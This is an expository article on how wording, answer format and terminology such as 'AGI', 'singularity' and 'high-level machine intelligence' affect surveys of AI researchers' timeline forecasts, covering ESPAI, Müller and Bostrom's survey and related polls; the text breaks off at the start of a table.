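# Wording Effects in Surveys of AI Researchers: "AGI", "Singularity" and "High-Level Machine Intelligence"

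## What these surveys ask and what a framing effect is

Forecasts of when machines will match or surpass people at work often come from surveys of AI researchers, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one version of its main question, it asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. In another version it asked about every occupation instead of every task, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

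Both figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the main paper on that survey. The survey was the third Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), after rounds in 2016 and 2022. When Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they knew of 19 surveys that had asked when human-level or general AI would arrive, the earliest from 1972. They noted that the definitions varied between surveys.

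### From three answers to one forecast

A timeline question describes an event and asks when it will happen. In the ESPAI surveys, the event is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions tell respondents to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what society will adopt. Respondents should also assume that science continues without major disruption.

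Each respondent's forecast consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities format, the survey supplies the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and the respondent fills in the number of years until the event becomes that likely. In the fixed-years format, the survey supplies the years (10, 20 and 40 years from now for HLMI) and the respondent fills in the probabilities. AI Impacts randomly assigned half the respondents to each format.

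Three points do not make a forecast for every year, so the analysts draw a curve through them. The curve is a cumulative distribution function: its height at *t* years from now, *F*(*t*), is the probability that the event has happened by then. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers fix its form, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*:

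*F*(*t*) = [1 / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*)] × ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

Here Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, a computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. If someone answers 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits closely, giving about 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

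The fit is not always that close. A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot match every set of three points, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some poor fits in the 2023 data. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A gamma curve also always reaches 100% eventually, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while some researchers think the event may never happen. The 2023 analysis treated "never" as 100,000,000 years. When Adamczewski refitted the data with more flexible curves that matched all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

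How the analysts combine the curves matters more. The ESPAI method is to average their heights. For each future year, add up the probability that every respondent's curve gives to that year and divide by the number of respondents:

*F̄*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

The headline year, 2047, is the point where this average curve crosses 50%, so it is quite possible that few or no respondents had that year in mind.

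A simpler summary is the median of everyone's 50% answers, but this can give a different year. Suppose three people put even odds at 15, 20 and 200 years. The median is 20, but at 20 years the third person's probability is still near zero, so the average probability is below 50%. With gamma curves of the same shape as in the earlier example, the average reaches 50% only at 29 years, when the three probabilities are about 79%, 67% and 5%. The median reflects only that the third person's date is later than the other two, while the average of the curves also reflects how little probability that person gives to the near future. Averaging the years themselves would be worse than either method, because the largest answers dominate the result. In the 2023 data, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50.

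The gap can also run the other way. Among ESPAI respondents who answered in years, Adamczewski found a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while Grace and colleagues put it at 17 years for the same group. The two summaries differ because opinion is lopsided or divided. On the occupations question, Adamczewski found that answers for dates such as 2080 and 2100 fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The average of such answers falls between the clusters, where there are few answers, and the median can jump from one cluster to the other.

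Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the fitted shapes and the median of the fitted scales, and drew a single curve from the two. Their reanalysis of the 2016 ESPAI answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2058, compared with 2061 under the AI Impacts method, though differences in data cleaning may account for part of this gap. Three years is small compared with the gap between 2047 and 2116, which the averaging method cannot fully explain because AI Impacts processed both of those answers in the same way. But a gap of a few years between two surveys may have nothing to do with what the respondents read.

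### What counts as a framing effect

The idea of a framing effect comes from the psychology of choice. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used "decision frame" to mean a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies involved in a choice. The frame a person adopts depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's habits and character. They argued that rational preferences should not reverse when only the frame changes, just as the taller of two mountains should not seem shorter when the viewer moves.

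Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration of a framing effect asks people to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option.

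Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400, and the two gambles also match. Tversky and Kahneman called the problems "effectively identical". Their argument depends on this, because if the two versions described different situations, people could choose differently without being inconsistent.

Later researchers have questioned it. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" may likewise suggest at least 400 deaths. On those readings, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested how much these omissions matter, with 1,697 American adults and four scenarios similar to the disease problem. With the usual incomplete descriptions, people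 took the gamble in 23.8% of choices when the wording was about gains and 47.5% when it was about losses. When both options were described with their good and bad outcomes, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. So even in the textbook case, a good part of the effect depends on what the descriptions leave out, though a smaller part remains when they are complete.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by changing how a question is asked without changing its meaning. A rough test for survey questions is whether someone with settled and consistent beliefs would have to give matching answers to both versions. If so, any systematic difference between randomly chosen groups is a framing effect. If not, the groups may simply be answering different questions.

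"How many years until the chance is 50%?" and "What is the chance within 20 years?" ask about the same probability curve, so a consistent person's answers would agree, and a mismatch between the two formats counts as a framing effect. A difference that comes from changing the threshold does not. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a consistent respondent should give it a date that is no later and probably earlier. The tasks and occupations wordings of 2023 are harder to classify. Grace and colleagues say that the gap between the answers would seem to be a framing effect insofar as the two terms refer to the same event, but they leave open whether respondents saw it that way.

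Forecasts of this kind may be sensitive to framing. In the preprint of the 2023 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that framing is more likely to matter for complex questions, and this one is very complex. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many of the others presumably worked out a date on the spot, relying mainly on the question itself. Adamczewski notes that a purist might describe expert opinion here as undefined or unstable rather than divided.

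### Four things that "wording" can mean

People who say that a survey result depends on the wording may have any of four things in mind: the name of the event, its definition, the format of the answer, or the context in which the question appears. An invented question helps to keep them apart. Suppose that a survey opens as follows:

> High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every kind of office work at least as well as a typical office worker. In how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that it exists?

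Each row below changes one part of this question and leaves the other three alone.

| Part | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "High-level machine intelligence means…" | "Artificial general intelligence means…", with the same definition after it |
| Definition | every kind of office work | nine in ten kinds of office work |
| Answer format | years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
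| Context | first question in the survey | same question, after one on when machines could replace a receptionist |

Only the second row changes the definition of the event. If respondents give earlier dates for "nine in ten" than for "every", that is a definition effect, and attentive respondents should show it.

The first row, a name effect, is the part of a difference in answers that comes from the term alone, with the definition held fixed. The term can change answers even though the definition should settle what it means. A researcher who already has a firm idea of what "artificial general intelligence" means, or a low opinion of people who talk about it, may skim the definition and answer from what they already associate with the term. When a survey gives a term with no definition, respondents have to infer the meaning from the name, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the name or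 the inferred meaning changed the answers.

The last row is a case of priming, in which something the respondent saw earlier, such as a previous question, an example, or the invitation email, influences their answer. Someone who has just pictured a machine greeting visitors and calming an angry customer may have a different sense of how hard office work is when they reach the main question. Instructions to assume something are hard to classify in this scheme. "Assume that science continues without disruption" is part of the question's context, but it also changes the question itself, because a respondent who expects a major war ought to give a different date once the war is ruled out.

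To isolate any one of these effects, a survey team needs a split-sample experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to two versions of the survey that differ in only one part. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the versions. If the name and the definition change together, the experiment can show that wording matters but not how much each change contributed. Comparing two separate surveys is weaker still, because the respondents differ and usually the year does too.

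### Where the terms come from

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes the origin of the term **artificial general intelligence (AGI)** in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel knew their working title, "Real AI", would be too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel learned afterwards that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper, now in the archives of the Foresight Institute. The paper warns about "advanced artificial general intelligence", alongside molecular nanotechnology, as a source of military danger.

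Goertzel and Pennachin chose "AGI" over "strong AI" partly because "strong AI" implies that all other AI is "weak", and partly because John Searle had already used that phrase for a thesis about machine minds. Goertzel acknowledges that "AGI" is also flawed, since no real system is fully general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. The term has since spread from a small research community to the largest AI companies, several of which describe AGI as their goal, but it still has no agreed definition.

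The term **singularity** comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the technological sense in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience in a 2005 book. It refers to a supposed point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that the future becomes unpredictable. The term therefore concerns what happens after machines reach a certain level, and a person can expect them to reach it without expecting runaway growth. ESPAI asks for the date of HLMI and, in a separate question, whether AI that does nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

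**Human-level AI** is a plain description that is hard to credit to any one person. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel used it in the title of their report on a 2009 expert survey. The term is easy to understand, but it leaves open, among other things, which humans set the level and whether a machine must match them at everything or only at most things.

**High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is a term from the surveys themselves. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it in a survey of 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts adopted it for ESPAI with a stricter definition. It is rarely used outside this literature, which is much of its appeal to questionnaire writers. Zhang and colleagues use "HLMI" for both high-level and human-level machine intelligence, and their 2019 survey asked about both. Researchers contacted for the first time got the human-level question, which set the threshold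 at 90% of economically relevant tasks. Those who had already answered in 2016 got the high-level question again, which required "every task".

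## Why survey authors avoided "AGI" and "singularity"

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) contains the first explicit argument for using a neutral term. Starting in November 2012, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and whether it would be good for humanity. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom was writing a book about the dangers of superintelligent machines. Some people shared that concern, while others ignored the subject or thought it was science fiction, so Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how expert opinion was distributed.

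### The argument for a new term

Survey authors had trouble wording their questions because questions about this subject tend either to need a long explanation or to put some people off. Putting people off lowers the response rate and can also bias the results. If the researchers who dislike a word also tend to expect later dates, and they close the page when they see it, the remaining answers will make the field look more optimistic than it is.

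Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid the terms "artificial intelligence", "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and "cognitive system" because these were already in circulation and would tie the questionnaire to certain groups or opinions. They did not explain their objection to each term, but other passages in their work suggest some reasons. They describe "artificial general intelligence" as the label of a small minority who think it is time to pursue general AI directly, so a survey about "AGI" could look like that minority's own project. Bostrom (2014) dropped "singularity" from *Superintelligence*, complaining that people used the word in many different senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations".

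The list surprisingly includes "artificial intelligence", the name of the respondents' own field. Bostrom recalls that the term fell into disrepute even among academics and their funders after the disappointments of the late 1980s. The term is also ambiguous. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, points out that people in the field generally use "AI" for a range of techniques in areas such as robotics and speech recognition, while others use it as shorthand for AGI or human-level AI. Under the first meaning, a speech recognition researcher might reasonably say that AI has existed for a long time.

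Müller and Bostrom called the notion of "human-level intelligence" elusive and said that it, too, provoked resistance. The term suggests a point on a single scale, but they were unsure whether intelligence could be measured, or even compared, along one dimension. A program that beats every chess player but cannot follow a children's story, for example, would be hard to place on such a scale.

Müller and Bostrom instead defined the event by what the machine can do and gave it a new name. A "high-level machine intelligence" was a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents can apply this definition without a theory of intelligence and without deciding whether the machine would really think. Müller and Bostrom added that such a machine would very likely pass the classic Turing test, in which a person converses with a hidden machine and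 tries to tell whether it is human.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) had already used "HLMI" to mean "human-level machine intelligence" in a conference poll in January 2011. It defined this as a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The report also used "AGI" for the same concept, placing the question about who will develop human-level machine intelligence under the heading "Who will develop AGI?"

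Changing "human" to "high" removed the disputed phrase from the name, but the comparison with humans stayed in the definition. One expert wrote back that they could not tell what a "typical human" was, and Müller and Bostrom had to persuade this person to answer.

They admitted to a larger fault in the word "most". In hindsight, they thought they should have said what share it meant, and whether they were counting professions or the people who work in them. Suppose an economy has ten professions, and three of them employ 70% of all workers. A machine that mastered only those three would count as HLMI if "most" refers to workers, but not if it refers to professions.

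### Four groups, one wording

The questionnaire fit on a single web page, with four questions about AI and three about the respondent. Respondents answered the main question, on the date of HLMI, in the fixed-probabilities format, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
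| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

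The years are medians. Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers (7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date). Counting them as very late dates could only have moved the medians later. The total of 170 is slightly misleading because it counts people who belonged to two groups twice.

The combined median for a 50% chance of HLMI is 2040, although three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or later. The AGI conference attendees, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses, also had a median of 2040. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the responses came from leading AI experts, and that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, used only the responses from the most-cited authors. He considered this group the only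 survey sample at the time that consisted mostly of AI scientists, was not dominated by enthusiasts and had an objective selection rule. Their median of 2050 therefore summarizes mainstream AI researchers' forecasts in this survey better than 2040 does, though it comes from 29 people.

### Why the gap between groups is not a name effect

AGI conference attendees gave a median of 2040 and the most-cited authors gave 2050. Both groups read the same question, which used a term other than "AGI" and defined it the same way for everyone, so the gap must come from who the respondents were or who chose to reply.

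The gap also depends on the measure used. The two groups' medians for a 10% chance are only two years apart, and the AGI attendees' mean answer for a 50% chance is 2073, slightly later than the other group's 2072.

The name could still have had an undetected effect. "AGI" might have changed everyone's predicted dates, or only those of the mainstream researchers. To test this, Müller and Bostrom would have needed to give half of each group the same definition under the name "AGI". They did not, so their data cannot show whether the neutral term made a difference.

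Other surveys suggest that the groups themselves differ. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at two mainstream AI conferences and at a joint conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI meeting. They avoided all terms of this kind and asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. Of the 164 complete responses, 119 came from the mainstream conferences and 45 from the human-level AI conference. The researchers then regressed the logarithm of each person's 50% answer on job role, region, gender and conference. The conference made a statistically significant difference to all the forecasts. Even though the question didn't name the event, attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and narrower ranges.

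AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted published predictions by the predictor's field. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This is weaker evidence on this point because the predictors chose their own words and made their predictions at different times over at least 12 years. AI Impacts suggests that such differences may arise because one group knows more than another, or because the people most optimistic about a line of research are the ones who take it up.

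In Walsh's survey from early 2017, median answers differed by up to 26 years between groups given the same wording. He reused the name HLMI and Müller and Bostrom's definition. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among 200 authors from AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Walsh offered a short list of dates instead of a free choice of year, and his respondents had first judged whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation. These design choices make his figures harder to compare with the 2050 given by the most-cited authors, but they do not affect the comparison among his three groups. Anyone who compared an "AGI" survey of enthusiasts with an "HLMI" survey of mainstream researchers could easily mistake a difference between the groups for an effect of the name.

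### How neutral the questionnaire was

Müller and Bostrom kept "artificial intelligence" out of their definition of HLMI, but respondents still saw the term elsewhere. They called the questionnaire "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", even though "artificial intelligence" was the first term on their own list of terms to avoid. Their letter to the most-cited authors opened by mentioning the recipient's prominence in "the field of artificial intelligence". This is easy to excuse, since it is hard to invite AI researchers to a survey without naming their field.

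The next part of the letter is harder to excuse. Müller and Bostrom told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Anyone who read that far knew, before seeing the first question, that one of the people asking took the dangers of such machines seriously. The coined term was there to prevent exactly this sort of association with an opinion. (AI Impacts later sent vaguer invitations and compared the response rates for different logos.)

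Many respondents also knew of Müller and Bostrom, who had organized or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them. They thought this difference helped explain the response rates, which ranged from 65% among the AGI attendees to 10% in the Greek association.

Müller and Bostrom openly used the first question to prime respondents. It asked them to tick the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, from a list that included neural networks, robotics and whole brain emulation, so that they would think about what HLMI would involve before saying when they expected it. Müller and Bostrom also checked whether supporters of a particular approach gave different dates, and found no relevant correlation.

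Nobody knows how the priming affected the forecasts, because every respondent saw the list first. It could have made the goal seem closer by offering 16 possible routes, or further away by making respondents think about what each route still lacks. About 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked the seventeenth option, that no method would ever contribute, yet only 7 answered "never" for a 50% chance. The rest must have left the date blank or named a year despite having just ruled out every method.

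Some people refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized AI research since the 1960s and had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference. He replied that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided, and added, "Even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time." Dreyfus objected to the subject itself, so a different name for the event would not have changed his mind. Müller and Bostrom considered his reply typical of a wider problem, which is that people who find HLMI unlikely or confused may be less willing to answer.

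To check for this, they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the 2011 conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than their group's mean and median, and the conference attendee's dates were earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom said they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. The check was also subject to non-response bias, since the other 25 people still did not answer and the three who did probably felt less strongly than Dreyfus.

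### How the term reached the AI Impacts surveys

When they prepared the first ESPAI survey in 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues consulted all the earlier surveys of AI experts and took the term HLMI from Müller and Bostrom. They wrote in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that they wanted to capture the widely discussed notions of "human-level AI" or "general AI". Müller and Bostrom had avoided the usual names for these ideas. HLMI was a more neutral label for the same ideas, which let the survey measure what people thought about them without using a word that annoyed some of them.

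Grace and colleagues pointed out that previous surveys often used easier definitions than theirs and so should give earlier dates, other things being equal. They gave no separate argument for the name "high-level machine intelligence".

### Objections to coined terms

A coined term has drawbacks, and respondents to the first survey ran into several. The most obvious is that the term is unfamiliar. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a web page of remarks that respondents left at the end of the survey, has many examples of people treating it that way. One refers to "what you brand HLMI". Others used words they already knew. An anonymous respondent asked what would become of humankind "when the singularity is achieved", Robert Wenzel found it nearly impossible to predict "when AGI will happen", and Claudius Gros complained that the questions neglected the motivational side of "human-level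 AI". If people translate the new term into an old one before they answer, the old associations return. These may also differ between respondents, and the analysts cannot see which ones influenced the answers.

One argument for using an unfamiliar term is that it gives people a reason to read the definition. Respondents who wrote "AGI" in their comments may still have read the definition and applied it carefully. One anonymous respondent clearly had read it, and objected that HLMI, as defined, might be much easier to build than AGI, because a machine that combined many narrow techniques could perform most professions without being generally intelligent. If the question had used "AGI" with the same definition, this respondent would have had to choose between the definition and their own understanding of the word. It is unknown how many respondents interpreted HLMI as AGI, because only some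 left comments.

A second objection is that when a name has no meaning of its own, respondents have only the definition to rely on, so any fault in it affects their answers. Rolf Pfeifer, a robotics researcher, was not sure what "most human professions" meant, and remarked that the range of professions would have changed completely by the time HLMI arrived. J. Mark Bishop, a critic of claims about machine minds, asked whether one machine had to master all these professions or whether a separate system for each would count. Another respondent observed that "scientist" could count as one profession or as hundreds, and that counting it as hundreds would make "most" harder to reach. Caspar Bowden wondered whether the definition required robots with human-like bodies, since a machine without a body could be an accountant but not a tennis player.

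A label with no settled meaning can also make a change of definition easy to miss. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition, and Grace and colleagues acknowledged in their paper's supplement that their own was more demanding. They still called his question "almost identical" to theirs, and took the similar dates as a sign that their results held beyond machine learning.

But a familiar term needs a definition just as much. If a survey leaves "AGI" undefined, respondents supply their own meanings and the problem goes unnoticed. Pfeifer and Bishop could point to gaps in the HLMI definition because it was written down, and later authors could then try to close them. Muehlhauser suggested counting a machine as HLMI if it could match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on an official American list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.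 *FAQ*, Grace's page on the ESPAI methods, describes a different remedy: test respondents said aloud what they thought the questions meant while taking the survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues went furthest by leaving out the name and asking only about percentages of tasks. This works well in a questionnaire, but people who discuss the results will still want a name for the event.

The third objection is that a neutral term does not stay neutral. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom himself presented the survey's results as forecasts of "human-level machine intelligence", the phrase he and Müller had set out to avoid. In 2016, during the dispute about the book, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticized Bostrom's reliance on the survey and polled 80 fellows of a leading AI association about "superintelligence" instead. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*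 (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) defended Bostrom's data and also called the event "human-level machine intelligence". TIME (2024) used the same phrase for the HLMI forecasts from ESPAI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) even treats HLMI as a version of the rival term AGI, listing it, with Müller and Bostrom's wording, as one of several definitions.

Much of this happened in books, articles and reports about the surveys, and it matters to a forecast only if respondents know about it. Grace thinks it unlikely that many people in a worldwide survey recognize even the research team. If HLMI did become a loaded term among researchers, survey authors could coin another, but they would lose the comparison with earlier rounds. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016 so that it can measure changes in opinion. For that purpose, a term can have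 some associations as long as they stay the same from one round to the next. If they grow stronger, the name could account for part of an apparent change of opinion.

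## Evidence on the names themselves

Müller and Bostrom expected the familiar names to distort their results. A split-sample experiment could test this by giving all respondents the same definition but labeling it "artificial general intelligence" for half of them and "high-level machine intelligence" for the other half. No published survey of AI researchers appears to have done this with those two names or with "singularity", so the size and direction of the name effect among researchers are unknown.

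This is a little surprising, because survey teams have randomized many other things. AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to different answer formats, and to questions about either tasks or occupations, but the task and occupation questions differ in how they describe the event as well as in what they call it. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues used both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence, but it defined them differently and asked about them in groups of 289 and 49 people that were not randomly assigned.

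The remaining evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns what researchers know and feel about the words, some comes from surveys that used "AGI" without a comparison group, and the best experiments surveyed members of the public.

### Do researchers recognize "AGI"?

A name can only bring associations to mind in people who have met it before. In late 2024 the AI researcher Leo Gao told friends that half the people at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, would not know what AGI is. To check, Gao asked people in the conference hall what the letters stand for. According to Gao's essay *My hobby*, 63% of the 38 people who answered were correct. The wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

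With 38 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 77%, so Gao's original guess of half could still be right. Gao repeated the question at NeurIPS 2025 with 115 people, which reduced the margin of error to about nine percentage points. Neither sample was random, because Gao approached whoever was walking past. A conference crowd also includes students, recruiters and others who would not be invited to a survey of published authors.

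The question was also about the abbreviation rather than the idea. Someone who follows debates about human-level AI closely might still fail to recall what the letters stand for when asked in a corridor, while knowing the full term doesn't imply having an opinion about it. A few people who consider AGI an empty slogan may also have said no to end the conversation, although Gao describes those who didn't know as confused.

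Even with these caveats, the result suggests that "AGI" is not a loaded term for the whole field. For perhaps a third of the people Gao met, the abbreviation carried about as little meaning as "HLMI". If a survey defined it, those people would rely on the definition, which is the purpose of a coined term, but without one they would guess. Writing the term out in full would help, since "artificial", "general" and "intelligence" are ordinary words, but working out a meaning from those words is different from recalling ten years of arguments about AGI.

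Recognition probably also varies between people with different views on AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning how well they knew certain technical terms. A third had never heard of "the AI alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, or had only heard of it. The share was 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The respondents least worried about AI risk were also the least familiar with such terms. Field did not ask whether people knew "AGI", but if familiarity with it varies in a similar way, the name would mean most to those who already hold strong views about the subject.

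There is better evidence that AI researchers care about labels. AAAI (2025), the field's main scientific association, reports that before the rise of deep learning, many machine learning researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence" and preferred to stress its statistical rigor. This supports Müller and Bostrom's worry that a word can put researchers off, but it doesn't show that a word changes their forecasts. Researchers who keep "AI" out of a grant application are protecting their reputations, which an anonymous survey answer wouldn't affect.

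"Intelligence" appears in nearly all of these names and may be their most contested part. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Respondents chose from a list the criteria that mattered for their own use of the word. They most often chose generalization (86%), adaptability (83%) and reasoning (83%), and the choices hardly differed between fields or career stages. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. For each of the three leading criteria, between 54% and 59% said these systems lacked it.

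Respondents agreed about the criteria but not about whether the word "intelligent" applied to current systems. Only 16.2% named building intelligent systems as a goal of their research, and they were more likely to call current systems intelligent. They may have a higher opinion of the systems or just be more comfortable with the word. A survey that only uses the word cannot distinguish between these explanations.

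Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, and many of them left after the background questions. Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested volunteers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence, though people also abandon online surveys out of boredom. If they are right, "high-level machine intelligence" is less neutral than it looks, and replacing it with "artificial general intelligence" would keep the most troublesome word, "intelligence".

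### Surveys that put "AGI" in the question

Several surveys have used the term, but they don't show how researchers respond to it, although people sometimes cite them for that. They differ mainly in how much their questions relied on the name, rather than a definition, to convey the meaning.

The choice of name had very little effect in the oldest of these surveys. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference in Washington. Respondents estimated when AI would reach each of four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives the median dates for the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

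Respondents therefore dated milestones, some fairly concrete, and treated them as separate, making distinctions that a single question about "AGI" would have hidden. One thought Nobel-level science would come before the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass the test. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through progress in language processing alone, without being as intelligent as a child. When some asked which Turing test was meant, the survey team encouraged them to think of an hour's conversation instead of five minutes.

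The write-ups of the survey returned to the broader names. The magazine summary reports that most of the experts were optimistic about "AGI coming fairly quickly", while the journal version by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), *How long until human-level AI?*, uses "human-level AI" in its title. The survey provides some evidence of when AGI enthusiasts expected the milestones, but not of how they reacted to the term "AGI", which was in the name of the conference they were attending.

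After the 2011 AGI conference, Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed the participants to ask when "AGI (however I define it) will be effectively implemented", which left each respondent to define the term. The options were before 2030, 2030–2049, 2050–2099, after 2100 and never. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that of the 60 people who replied, nearly half chose before 2030 and nearly 90% chose a date before 2100.

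The phrase "however I define it" makes the lack of a shared definition explicit, but it also means that two people who ticked the same box may have been predicting different things. One could have been thinking of a program that holds a good conversation, and the other of a machine that can run a laboratory.

Mills considers the results fairly similar to those of 2009, although one survey asked about milestones and the other about AGI. The comparison is too loose to show that the name made no difference, because the options in 2011 were decades wide, the earlier poll had 21 respondents, and the answers for the four milestones were spread out.

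The name is a less likely explanation than the standard set or the people polled for the large gap between a 2006 poll and a question that used "AGI". In 2006, organizers polled academics at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, most of whom did not work on AGI. Goertzel and colleagues report that the poll asked when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". Of the respondents, 41% answered more than 50 years (after 2056) and another 41% answered never, while nearly 90% of the answers to the "AGI" question were dates before 2100. "Every aspect" is a very demanding standard, and Walsh noted that AGI conference attendees gave earlier dates even under neutral wording.

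The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey is more informative because its respondents were mainstream researchers. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language.) Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, analyzed answers from 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, and four of these dealt with AGI and large-scale risks:

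| Statement, shortened | Uses "AGI"? | Agree |
|---|---|---|
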